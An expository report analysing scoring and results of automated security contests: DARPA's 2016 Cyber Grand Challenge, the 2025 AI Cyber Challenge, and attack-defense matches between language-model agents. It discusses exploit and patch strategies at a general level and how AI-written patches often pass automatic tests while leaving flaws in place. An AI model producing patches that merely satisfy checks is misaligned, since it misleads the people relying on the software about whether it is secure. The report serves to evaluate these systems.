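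Mechanical Phish's patches also did worse than expected. In tests on programs from the qualifying event, fewer than 2% had broken a program or slowed it unacceptably. In the final, it withdrew 17 of its 78 patches, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it too much. After one patch in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped, so it withdrew those patches too. It earned 3,808 points in rounds 40 to 42, while untouched services would have earned 8,700.

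The team then recalculated its score under three other strategies:

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything, as it did | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch, but attack as before | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | First |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | Third |

Team Shellphish assumed that once any team had exploited a service, the attack would also have worked against the entries that never patched, in that round and every later one. This assumption is harsh, since an attacker might have failed or stopped, but the idle entry still beat the real one.

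Under this rule, an idle entry keeps running the original programs, so its availability stays close to 1 and it never has a round of downtime. Its security factor starts at 2 and falls only when a rival's attack succeeds, which never happened on 62 of the 82 services. On the other 20, the factor fell to 1, so the idle entry still collected half of its usual score. Teams that patched were certain to lose points for downtime, even though the break-ins they were trying to prevent were rare. The idle entry's evaluation factor stayed at 1, but the active teams seldom did much better because they had so few working attacks.

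The final had 1,422 service-rounds, counting each service once for every round it was in play. A system earned 200 points per service-round for a service that it left untouched and nobody broke into, so if all seven systems had done nothing, each would have scored 284,400, more than Mayhem's winning score. According to the released score data, at least one attack succeeded in 259 of the service-rounds. Deducting 100 points for each of those gives a system that did nothing 258,500, which would also have placed third. Shellphish's figure is lower because Shellphish assumed that attacks continued after their last recorded success.

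The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the points the leading teams lost to poor availability. Mechanical Phish captured 402 flags and lost flags in 68 service-rounds, while Mayhem captured 187 and lost flags in 160. If each captured flag represents one rival hit in one round, perfect availability would have given Mechanical Phish about 291,000 points and Mayhem about 275,000. Mechanical Phish therefore lost roughly 36,000 points to downtime and impaired services and Mayhem fewer than 5,000, so Mayhem won mainly because it interfered less with its own services.

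### The organizers' reasons

Price and colleagues wanted a scoring rule that favored no particular technique, discouraged collusion, reproduced the pressures on real security products and needed no human judges. They multiplied the factors so that a team could not win by excelling at only one part of the contest.

The zero for a round in which a team replaced a program represented the cost of downtime in a real business, and was also meant to stop teams from constantly replacing their programs as a defense. The organizers penalized poor performance because many security products fail by slowing things down. They also hoped the penalty would push teams to repair the particular flaw instead of wrapping the whole program in general protections, which tend to use more memory and time.

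This second aim partly failed. The services were so small that even a modest addition could look like a large overhead, so the organizers padded them with unneeded data and computation. Some teams discovered the padding, removed it and used the freed resources for general protections. Many replacements used fewer resources than the originals. The organizers also kept the exact performance measurements secret to prevent gaming, which led some teams to misjudge their overhead. All but two teams avoided network filters, whose effect on performance they could not predict.

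The change to the security factor mattered most for the idle entry. In the qualifying event, the organizers tested every replacement against their own proofs of vulnerability. A replacement that stopped none of them got a security factor of 0, so a team that submitted the original program unchanged scored nothing. Price and colleagues dropped these tests for the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs, and a proof written for the original would probably not work on later versions.

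That concern about measuring progress during the game was reasonable, but it left each team's security factor entirely dependent on its six rivals. A team received the same factor of 2 whether it had repaired a flaw or nobody had found it. The organizers later wrote that using their own proofs in the final might have given teams more reason to defend and better shown the teams' patching ability. A fixed set of known attacks would have penalized teams for leaving those flaws in place, though it could not have tested for flaws the organizers had missed.

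Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* defends DARPA by arguing that the outcome was hard to foresee and was a coincidence of the teams' scores. That is fair for the exact placings, but the scoring rules themselves were generous to idle systems. In Price and colleagues' two-team example, a system facing an idle opponent earns 2 whether it defends flawlessly or does nothing.

### What the replays can support

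A replay changes one team's moves and keeps everyone else's as logged, but the other teams might have behaved differently. For example, rivals may have held back attacks during the competition because every possible target had already patched. Team Shellphish thinks this was uncommon, since Mayhem patched only ten services and so nearly always offered an unpatched target. That is a good argument for attacks that already existed, but it doesn't show what the systems would have done with different feedback.

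The replay also leaves the rivals' totals unchanged, which is a more serious problem for a claim about rank. If Mechanical Phish had done nothing, its rivals would have kept the flags it took from them. Rubeus, in fourth place, finished 3,919 points behind the hypothetical idle entry and lost flags in 87 service-rounds. It lost up to about 100 points in each, or more if it was successfully attacking other teams through the same service. If Mechanical Phish alone was responsible for the losses in around 40 of those service-rounds, Rubeus could have finished ahead of the idle entry and taken third place. An idle team would also have been an easier target, which would have raised its attackers' evaluation factors.

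Measurement noise was also large compared with the margins. In the first round of a service, before anyone could have patched it, every team ran the same program, yet average availability ranged from 0.9824 for Shellphish to 0.9985 for CSDS. This spread of 1.6 percentage points is more than three times the 0.5% by which the idle entry beat the real Mechanical Phish, or the 0.5% by which patching after attacking would have beaten Mayhem. Shellphish had considered that strategy before the final but worked out only afterward that it would have been best.

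The replays are therefore good evidence that an idle entry would have scored about as well as the third-placed system, but weak evidence that it would have placed exactly third. The conclusion that Shellphish patched too much is much safer, because the log directly records how much downtime lowered its score. These results don't show that patching is generally a bad strategy under the rule. Price and colleagues point out that patching before being hit could have been best if many working attacks had been in play, so the idle entry's score reflects the attackers in this final as much as the value of defense.

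### A game model of attacking and patching

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), by Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues including Shellphish founder Giovanni Vigna, models the choice between attacking and patching as a game played over many rounds. The game has two players and one software flaw that both may discover. A player who knows about the flaw can attack, release a patch, or stockpile the knowledge for later, while a player who doesn't can only wait.

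Attacking is risky in this model because the victim may detect the attack, work out how it was done and use it in return. A patch can also reveal the flaw to an opponent who studies it before everyone has installed it. Five parameters therefore describe each player: its chance of discovering the flaw in each round, its chance of capturing and reusing an attack, the time it needs to patch all its machines, the time it needs to turn a patch into an attack, and its gain from each round of successful attacking.

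Neither player knows for certain whether the other has found the flaw, so each keeps a probability, b. Let p be the other player's chance of discovering the flaw in a round, and q its chance of capturing an attack. If nobody attacks,

new b = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)

and if the first player attacks and sees no sign that the other captured the attack,

new b = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)(1 − q)

With b = 0, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.1 after a quiet round but to 0.55 after an attack. The model chooses actions by working backward from a final round, after which the game is worth nothing. If V is the value of a situation to player 1 and R is its gain in the current round, then

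V(now) = max over player 1's actions of min over player 2's actions of [ R + expected V(next round) ]

In one example, player 2 gains 20 times as much from an attack as player 1 does and captures 90% of the attacks against it, but player 1 can patch faster. Player 1 does best to release a patch at once and attack two rounds later, while player 2 is still installing it. In another example, both players do best to patch and never attack, whereas earlier models concluded that at least one side should always attack. When Bao and colleagues removed the chance of capturing attacks from the second example, both players attacked until the end. When the researchers slowed player 2's patching, player 1 attacked.

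These results depend on the strong assumptions that one player's gain is always the other's loss, that both players are rational, and that each knows the other's abilities. They also assume that finding a flaw includes knowing how to exploit it, that flaws don't affect one another, and that nobody bluffs, for example by pretending to be unable to attack. The calculation considers only pure strategies. Some games, including the earlier one with three families of attack, have no equilibrium in pure strategies. For those games, the formula gives only what player 1 can guarantee without randomizing.

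To apply the model to the tournament, Bao and colleagues treated each service as a separate game between Mechanical Phish and all the other teams combined. They replaced the model's gains with the tournament's scores. Because those scores are not zero-sum, the researchers computed the equilibrium for the current round only, which leaves out much of the model's reasoning about later rounds.

They ran two simulations. In the first, they estimated the teams' abilities from roughly the first 80 rounds and used the model to choose Mechanical Phish's actions in the last rounds, which involved 11 services. Its score on those services rose from 38,598.7 to 40,733.3, improving on five and falling on none. In the second, they estimated abilities from only the first 15 rounds and simulated the whole game. Mechanical Phish's total rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place. At least in the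 first simulation, the modified system did better partly by withdrawing patches once it had data on how much they reduced availability.

An improvement of about 14,000 points is large for this contest, but Shellphish's own replay gained about 12,600 by never patching. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from patching less, although the two calculations make different assumptions, so the difference between them is not a precise measure of what the model adds. The first simulation is the fairer test because it estimates abilities from one part of the game and scores decisions in another. But it still uses the same six opponents, and their recorded moves don't change in response to the new strategy.

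## The AI Cyber Challenge and the correctness of automated patches

A system that did nothing in the 2016 final could have placed around third, because untouched services kept earning points. DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), awarded points only for finding, repairing or correctly assessing flaws, so an idle system would have scored zero. The organizers also replaced the small purpose-built programs of 2016 with real open-source software and had people review the patches afterward. The contest therefore gives fairly direct evidence of how often an automated patch passes its tests without properly repairing the flaw.

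### The 2025 final

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in 2024, and seven reached the final. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the final from its official database and the systems' source code. Their group includes members of the winning team, of two other finalist teams and of the company that ran the contest. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help and faced no live opponent. Each could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not touch their systems once the round had begun. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated patching, points out that a single failure could therefore stop a system for good.

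The organizers set 53 challenges, each a version of a project written in C or Java. Five did not count toward the score because they lacked a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to part of a project. The other 48 came from 24 projects, including the file transfer tool curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox, and contained 63 planted flaws. The organizers wrote most of these flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that they would not be in language models' training data. In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a proposed change to the code and had six hours to find any flaw that the change introduced or exposed.

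### Points for proofs and patches

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four kinds of submission that could earn points:

| Submission | Maximum points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | The input reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 6 | It stops every known crash from at least one flaw, and the program passes its functional tests |
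| Report check | 1 | The system correctly judges whether a report of a suspected flaw is right |
| Bundle | 7 | It correctly links two or more of a proof, a patch and a report that concern the same flaw |

The functional tests serve as an availability check. DARPA (2025) gave a patch three times as many points as a proof to favor repair over discovery.

Proofs, patches and report checks lost value over time. The organizers multiplied the points for each by

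0.5 + (time left) / (2 × time allowed)

so an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. A correct bundle was worth half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for including a report. An incorrect bundle lost points instead. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but the guide sets the report bonus to zero for an incorrect bundle, which limits the loss to 4.

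The score for a challenge was the sum of all these points times an accuracy multiplier:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. At r = 0.5 the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, a reduction of about 6%. At r = 0.4 it is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704, a reduction of about 13%. Both agree with the reductions that Zhang and colleagues report.

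Suppose a system has 12 hours for a challenge. It submits a valid proof after three hours and a valid patch after six, then bundles them:

proof: 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75

patch: 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5

bundle: 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) = 3.125

The total is 9.375. If the system also submitted three bad patches, half of its six submissions would be accurate (r = 0.5) and its score would fall to 8.79. With 12 bad patches, r would be 0.2 and the score would be 5.54.

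The first few mistakes lower the score very little. Suppose the system in this example has made no errors and is considering a speculative patch for a second flaw just before the deadline. A correct patch would add 3 points, while a wrong one would subtract less than 0.04, so the patch is worth submitting if it has more than about a 1% chance of being correct. After three bad patches, the required chance rises to about 12%. The multiplier therefore discourages many guesses on one challenge much more than a few guesses on each.

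The guide's definition of an inaccurate submission also covers more than patches that don't work. If a system replaced a patch with a better one for the same flaw, the patch the organizers didn't score counted as inaccurate. A patch that failed only the functional tests didn't affect accuracy, because developers normally revise a change after a failed test.

### Results and conflicting counts

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. An earlier version of the announcement gave the number of planted flaws as 70, but DARPA later corrected it. The patch total is consistent with the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who separately tested two simpler agents that could patch 36 of the planted flaws. The finalists patched 27 of those 36 and 16 others, for a total of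 43.

In the final, the systems patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of the 63 planted. DARPA mislabels the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". From the semifinal to the final, the patch rate rose from 25% to 68% of planted flaws, but only from 68% (15 of 22) to 80% of the flaws found. Most of the gain therefore came from finding more flaws, although the two rounds had different rules and challenges.

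The counts of real flaws, meaning those nobody had planted, also differ. On August 8, 2025, DARPA announced that the competing systems had found 18 and produced patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects and say 12 of those flaws were patched. The later count is the better one to use, though both may be right for their dates, since sorting crashes into distinct flaws takes time and the later count drew on the full competition database.

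DARPA's cost per success needs more caution because the count of successes behind it probably includes many duplicate proofs. The AIxCC results presentation gives total spending of $359,000 and about $152 for each successful proof, patch, report check or bundle, which implies some 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. Dividing the same spending by the 43 planted flaws that were patched gives about $8,300 each, though the money also paid for the other results.

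### Reliability and Theori's penalty

These are the final scores, with the accuracy of each team's patches:

| Team | Final score | Points lost to the multiplier | Patches counted | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 100% |
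| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 3 | 33.3% |

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept working. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases in which the organizers released challenges. The most likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge whose 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or nearly a terabyte in all, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs, after Team Atlanta's, but a bug in how it submitted patches left it with only 14.2 points for them. Team Atlanta's system also had a failure, silently failing on every Java challenge from one project, Apache POI.

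Many of the flaws weren't especially hard to find or repair. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model, using ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until it crashes. Their two simpler patching agents correctly repaired 31 and 33 flaws. They estimate that a system applying these standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which team had the best method of finding or repairing flaws. A low score could result from a poor method or from an operational failure such as a full disk, and it's often impossible to tell which from the logs.

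The accuracy multiplier decided second place. Before it was applied, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. It took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits, so Trail of Bits finished 8.7 points ahead and won $3 million, while Theori won $1.5 million. Most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges, a pattern the multiplier penalizes most heavily. A more cautious Theori may still not have finished second, because some of its riskier submissions may have earned points. Trail of Bits (2025) attributes the team's result to accurate bundling. All 19 of its bundles were correct, and they earned 65.1 points to Theori's 49.8.

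### Patches that pass every automatic test

A semantically incorrect patch passes the automatic checks but leaves the flaw in place or breaks the program's intended behavior. To measure how common such patches are, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two baseline agents outside the contest. One was MultiRetrieval, a simple program from Team Atlanta's system that lets a language model search the code and propose a patch. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the organizers made the challenges.

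The agents had an easier job than the finalists because they received a working proof and the crash report for each flaw. Each agent ran three times per flaw and could produce up to three patches per run. An automatic test then built the patched program, ran the proof again and ran the functional tests. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed.

The reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing results (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). These seem to be counts of flaws rather than individual patches, since subtracting the rejections leaves 33 and 31, the numbers of flaws that the agents could correctly repair. On that reading, MultiRetrieval appeared to repair 90% of the planted flaws but actually repaired 49%, while Claude Code appeared to repair 84% and repaired 52%. The automatic checks also wrongly ranked MultiRetrieval ahead of Claude Code, although the difference between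 them is small.

The reviewers found five kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong cause | Limiting how many times a loop can repeat, without correcting the reason it never ended |
| Incomplete repair | Correcting one piece of code that uses a faulty memory function, but not the function itself |
| Changed behavior | Producing the wrong colors at the edges of converted images |
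| New flaw | Removing a call that releases memory, so the program never gives it back |
| Missing specialist knowledge | Confusing the length that a network packet states for itself with a verified length |

An incomplete repair may let an attacker reach the same flaw another way. Wrong colors don't help an attacker, but they make the software worse for its users, as downtime does in an attack-defense CTF. Zhang and colleagues give examples of each kind of error rather than totals, so the 38% and 46% don't measure how many patched programs an attacker could still break into.

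Errors like these are hard to prevent with more of the same tests. *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*, by the winning team, Team Atlanta, calls patching partially verifiable. A program can check that a patch compiles, passes its tests and stops the known crash, but it can't fully check that the patch is correct. Team Atlanta's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* describes models that correctly identified the cause of a flaw but still wrote the wrong patch.

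The two highest-scoring finalists did better than the baseline agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate. None of Shellphish's 11 patches were inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering, including five minutes of fuzzing after each patch, and partly to the flaws Shellphish happened to patch. Eleven patches are also too few to establish a very low error rate, since a system that is right 80% of the time would get all 11 right about 9% of the time.

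Under these rules, delaying a patch for five minutes of fuzzing would have reduced its value by only about 0.04 points in a six-hour challenge. Most teams skipped this step, although several tested their patches against more than one proof or asked a language model to reflect on failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that each of the more accurate systems used at least one of these three practices. They did not test the practices separately, so the benefit of each is unknown.

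The three least accurate teams, Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, were the only ones whose systems would patch a suspected flaw without first proving that it existed. This can produce bad patches, but Zhang and colleagues suspect a different problem at Theori and Fuzzing Brain, whose systems generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. These two teams' low accuracy rates therefore may not mean that more than two-thirds of their repairs were wrong. The finalists' accuracy rates are not strictly comparable with the baseline agents' results, both because of this duplication and because the finalists chose which patches to submit, while the baseline agents attempted every flaw.

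### Testing patches against every team's proofs

In the semifinal, a system needed its own proof before it could earn points for a patch. After each deadline in the final, the organizers grouped every team's valid proofs by the flaw they triggered and added their own. They accepted a patch for a flaw only if it stopped every crash in that flaw's group.

The scoring guide gives an example with ten proofs of four flaws. Team A has one proof of the first flaw, but its patch must also stop two crashes from team B, one from team D and one from the challenge's authors. Neither the other teams nor the challenge's authors have a proof of the fourth flaw, so team C's patch for it is tested only against team C's own proof. The test is therefore weakest for a flaw that only one team finds. This weakness probably affected the real flaws most, because the organizers usually had not known about them.

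The pooled proofs created some adversarial pressure, somewhat like a held-out attacker. A patch had to stop inputs from as many as six independently built systems, and the system that wrote it never saw those inputs and so could not adjust the patch to them. The functional tests were less protected, because a system could check whether its patch had passed and resubmit after a failure without harming its accuracy.

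Pooling also meant that a patch could earn credit for repairing flaws its own system had not proved. In shadowsocks, a proxy program, the organizers planted the same mistake at five places in one long function. Three systems repaired flaws there that they had not proved, some by recognizing the pattern and correcting every instance. But the scoring did little to encourage such broad repairs. Under the guide's formula, one patch earned at most 6 points whether it repaired one flaw or five, while five separate patches could earn up to 30.

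However, the rival systems had written their proofs to crash the original program, not to defeat a patch. A team earned no points if its proof exposed a rival's faulty repair. Submitting another proof of the same flaw could even lower its score, because only the latest proof counted and later proofs were worth less. All seven systems also fuzzed the programs, often through the same harnesses, so their proofs may have reached a flaw in similar ways.

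Suppose there are ten ways to trigger a flaw and a patch blocks nine of them. If each of six rivals has a proof that uses one of the ten, chosen independently at random, the patch passes with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If all six use the same one because they rely on similar tools, it passes 90% of the time. An attacker who reads the patch and looks for the unblocked trigger can succeed every time.

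The final tested each patch once, against a fixed set of inputs, so it could not show how long the patched software would resist attack. Measuring that would require repeated attacks, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, ideally by attackers who can study each patch. Human review helps because an expert can notice a weakness that no proof of vulnerability has exploited, but the reviewers also judged each patch only once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests let systems attack their competitors' patches, and they call for better ways to evaluate semantic correctness.

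### Later tests on the competition's flaws

All seven teams agreed to release their systems, and the AIxCC archive also offers the challenges and infrastructure. Researchers have since used this material to test newer patching agents. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won the competition, ran ten combinations of coding agents and language models on 63 crashes from the final. Vaughan's *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026) reports that about 71% of the best combination's patches were correct, while Claude Code repaired 52% of flaws using the older model. Vaughan also reports that upgrading from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 made more difference than switching agent programs, and that groups of three agents consistently did better than single agents.

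Papers on other systems report higher totals on a different set of flaws. *PatchIsland*, which coordinates several patching agents, repaired 84 of 92 vulnerabilities in its developers' own evaluation. *Prism* (2026) repaired 77 of 92 taken from AIxCC. It did worse when the code that needed changing was missing from the crash report's list of active functions, repairing 13 of 21 such flaws (62%), compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%). The finalists had the same difficulty with several infinite loops in PDFBox, which they left unrepaired because a program that never finishes gives little indication of where the mistake is.

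Newer models are better at patching, but these tests probably overstate the improvement. PatchBench, a set of patching tests that Shen, Li and colleagues published in September 2026, checks whether a patch is secure and preserves correct behavior, as well as whether it stops the known crash. Vaughan (2026) reports in *PatchBench* that checking only the crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. Agents also reproduced the developers' own patches from memory in about one fix out of four. The competition's planted flaws had no developers' patches to remember when the contest began, but its challenges have been public since 2025. The original projects were public even earlier, and a model that remembers the unmodified code could restore it without working out what was wrong.

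## Matches between language-model agents that attack and defend

In an attack-defense match, the attacker is already working on the machine while the defender repairs it, whereas every patch in the AI Cyber Challenge faced attacks written for the original program. Researchers began publishing results from such matches between language-model agents in 2025. The results show how well particular models attack and defend, and how much their measured performance depends on what counts as success. They can't show what training attackers and defenders against each other would do, because none of the models learned from the matches.

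### Twenty-three matches on Hack The Box

Balassone and colleagues ran their 15-minute matches on Battlegrounds, an attack-defense service that Hack The Box has since closed. Each team had an identical Linux machine and two agents working at once, one attacking the opponent's machine and one defending the team's own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, inside CAI, an open-source framework from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. The defenders had full administrator access to their own machines, while the attackers started with only the address of the opponent's machine.

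A team earned 100 points for a flag from an ordinary user account, 200 for one from the account with full control, and up to 200 for availability. Losing a flag added to the opponent's score but did not reduce the team's own.

Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Nine of these ended 200–200 with no flags captured, but for different reasons that the score doesn't show. In four of the nine, no agent found a flaw or broke in. In two others, both defenders patched a flaw and both attackers failed.

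The match on a machine called Ashlee also ended 200–200. Team 1 captured a user flag but kept only half of its availability points, while team 2 captured nothing and stayed fully available:

team 1: 100 + 100 = 200

team 2: 0 + 200 = 200

Team 1 had also found and patched a flaw, which team 2 had not. Under DEF CON's multiplicative rule, with availability taken as the share of points kept, team 1 would have scored (100 − 0) × 0.5 = 50 and team 2 would have scored (0 − 100) × 1 = −100, so team 1 would have won.

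Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags. But in two of those, both teams captured a user flag and the team with better availability won. Flags therefore decided only one match, in which team 1 took both flags and won 350–100 despite keeping only 50 availability points. Attackers got into seven machines without finding a flag, perhaps partly for lack of time. The researchers calculate that if each of those break-ins had produced a user flag, 15 matches would have been decisive instead of 11.

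An idle team would have done well under these rules, much as in the 2016 final. If team 1 had left its machine alone in every match and kept all 200 availability points, and team 2's scores had stayed the same, team 1 would have won 8 matches, drawn 13 and lost 2. It actually won 2, drew 12 and lost 9. These assumptions favor the idle team, because some machines lost availability even though neither defender patched anything, and team 2 might have captured more flags from unpatched machines. Still, teams that patched a flaw averaged 153 availability points, compared with 167 for teams that didn't. This may be partly because defenders often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login.

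### What counts as a successful defense

The 23 matches produced 46 team deployments. The success rate for defense ranges from 15% to 72%, depending on the definition:

| Outcome | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
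| Defender patched a flaw, kept full availability and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |
| No intrusion, whatever the defender did | 33 | 71.7% |

Balassone and colleagues compare how often attackers gained access with how often defenders patched, and find that defenders did better. This advantage disappears when they apply the two stricter definitions. They rightly conclude that the result depends on the definition, but none of these comparisons is between tasks of equal difficulty.

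A defender with administrator access had to repair only one flaw, while an attacker had to complete a break-in from outside. The researchers judged from the agents' logs whether a defender had repaired a flaw, but as in the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch that looks right may be wrong. Hack The Box supplied no list of the flaws on each machine, so nobody knows how many remained open after a successful patch.

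The strictest definition has the opposite problem, because it counts a defender as failing after a single failed availability check, even when nobody broke in. It also counts a defender as succeeding when the attacker was simply incompetent. Many of the 33 attackers that failed might have failed against an unattended machine too, but the study included none for comparison.

Attackers got into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%), so there is no sign in this small sample that patching kept attackers out. They may have entered before the patch or through another flaw, and obvious flaws make a machine easier both to attack and to patch.

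Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter comparisons as "near-parity", which is too strong. For access against the strictest form of defense, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-percentage-point advantage for defenders to a 29.7-point advantage for attackers. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Balassone and colleagues present their results as a counterpoint to the view that AI favors attackers. According to that view, an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender must stop them all, organizations are slow to install repairs, and attackers can keep trying after they fail. In these matches, a defender could install a repair within seconds and an attacker had only 15 minutes to keep trying, so the format removed or reduced two of these supposed advantages instead of testing them. The researchers accept that the findings may not carry over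 to real organizations. They also suggest that language models are naturally better at recognizing flaws than at inventing attacks, but an experiment with one model in every role can't test that.

### Whether the statistical test is conservative

Balassone and colleagues compare the rates of access and patching with Fisher's exact test and report p = 0.019. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. The test treats the attack and defense results as independent, although they come from the same matches. The researchers call this conservative and say a paired analysis would only strengthen the finding.

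That is true only if the paired results are positively correlated. Let D be the defenders' success rate and A the attackers'. The variance of the difference, which measures its uncertainty, is

Var(D − A) = Var(D) + Var(A) − 2 Cov(D, A)

Assuming independence drops the last term, the covariance. If machines that are easy to patch are also easy to break into, the covariance is positive, and dropping it overstates the uncertainty, which is the conservative error. But good patches that stop attacks would tend to make the covariance negative. Dropping it would then understate the uncertainty, so we can't assume in advance that treating the terms as independent is safe.

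In the published match table, the correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.09. An exact paired test gives p = 0.017, so the claim holds for these data. It holds because patching did not visibly reduce break-ins.

A more important dependence is between the two teams in each match, which defend copies of the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both defenders patched a flaw or neither did, compared with about 12 expected if their results were unrelated. The 46 deployments therefore provide less information than 46 independent trials. A standard test that treats each match as one unit and randomly reverses the sign of its overall difference gives p of about 0.05. This is borderline evidence, and the test doesn't account for the four machines that appear twice in the table.

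Some of the results also look noisy. Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decisive matches, although both teams used the same model and team 1 consumed 36% more input tokens (the units of text a model processes). If the teams were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. On the Circus machine, team 1 won the first match and team 2 won the second. People also intervened during the matches, steering attackers toward methods that worked and redirecting defenders that had lost focus, so the success rates don't measure the performance of fully autonomous agents.

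Two of the paper's seven authors, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, list Alias Robotics as an affiliation, and the paper ends by recommending CAI to defenders. On its page *Attack & Defense CTF Benchmarks*, the company uses the 54.3% and 28.3% figures to promote CAI alongside claims about its own model, alias1, although every agent in the 23 matches ran on Claude. The company's interest in the results is a reason to want an independent replication. The researchers did publish the result of every match, so readers can check most of their conclusions.

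### Matches between different models

The attack-defense part of *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, also from Alias Robotics, set alias1 against two other models on ten machines that the company had built. Each match lasted 20 minutes, and each team again had one attacker and one defender. The results from alias1's side were:

| Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
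| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

These records are too short to rank the models. Two equal opponents who played six decisive matches would split them 4–2 or more unevenly over two-thirds of the time. Alias1 also beat Claude on the hardest machine and lost to it on one of the easiest, which is hard to explain by skill alone.

The scoring again weighted uptime heavily. The organizers' program checked each service every minute, so 20 minutes without a failure earned about 260 points, more than the 200 for a full-control flag. If neither side captured a flag, one extra failed check could decide the match. *CAIBench* reports few successful attacks and frequent service failures, so many results probably reflect which defender did less damage to its own machine.

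A second experiment compared complete agent products on the two easiest machines. CAI with alias1 played one match against each of four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. *CAIBench* reports that alias1's score was more than 2.6 times that of the next best agent, but this figure unfairly compares alias1's best score from four matches with each rival's only score. The paper also reports that Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6% of the points in their matches against alias1, leaving alias1 with 57.4%, or about 1.35 times as many. Even that smaller margin could come from the model, the framework or familiarity with the company's own machines, because all three differed at once.

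### Guiding agents with game theory

An agent's behavior can also change between matches if its instructions change. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense*, tried this with a method that adds strategic advice to an agent's prompt during play. It repeats these steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's log and draws an attack graph, a map of what the agent has found and which steps could lead from one point to another.
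2. A solver treats the graph as a zero-sum game. The attacker chooses a path, and the defender chooses where to look for intruders.
3. A language model turns the equilibrium into a short written summary.
4. The program places the summary in the agent's instructions, and the agent continues. The cycle repeats after roughly 80 uses of the agent's tools.

In one worked example, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to inspect one point 67% of the time and another 33% of the time, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 3.5%. This mixed strategy is optimal only for the graph that the model generated. If the graph is missing a path, the strategy doesn't cover it, and the real machine may be much easier to attack than the 3.5% suggests. The paper also contradicts itself about the graph's input scores, describing a high score as less effort for the attacker in one place and more in another.

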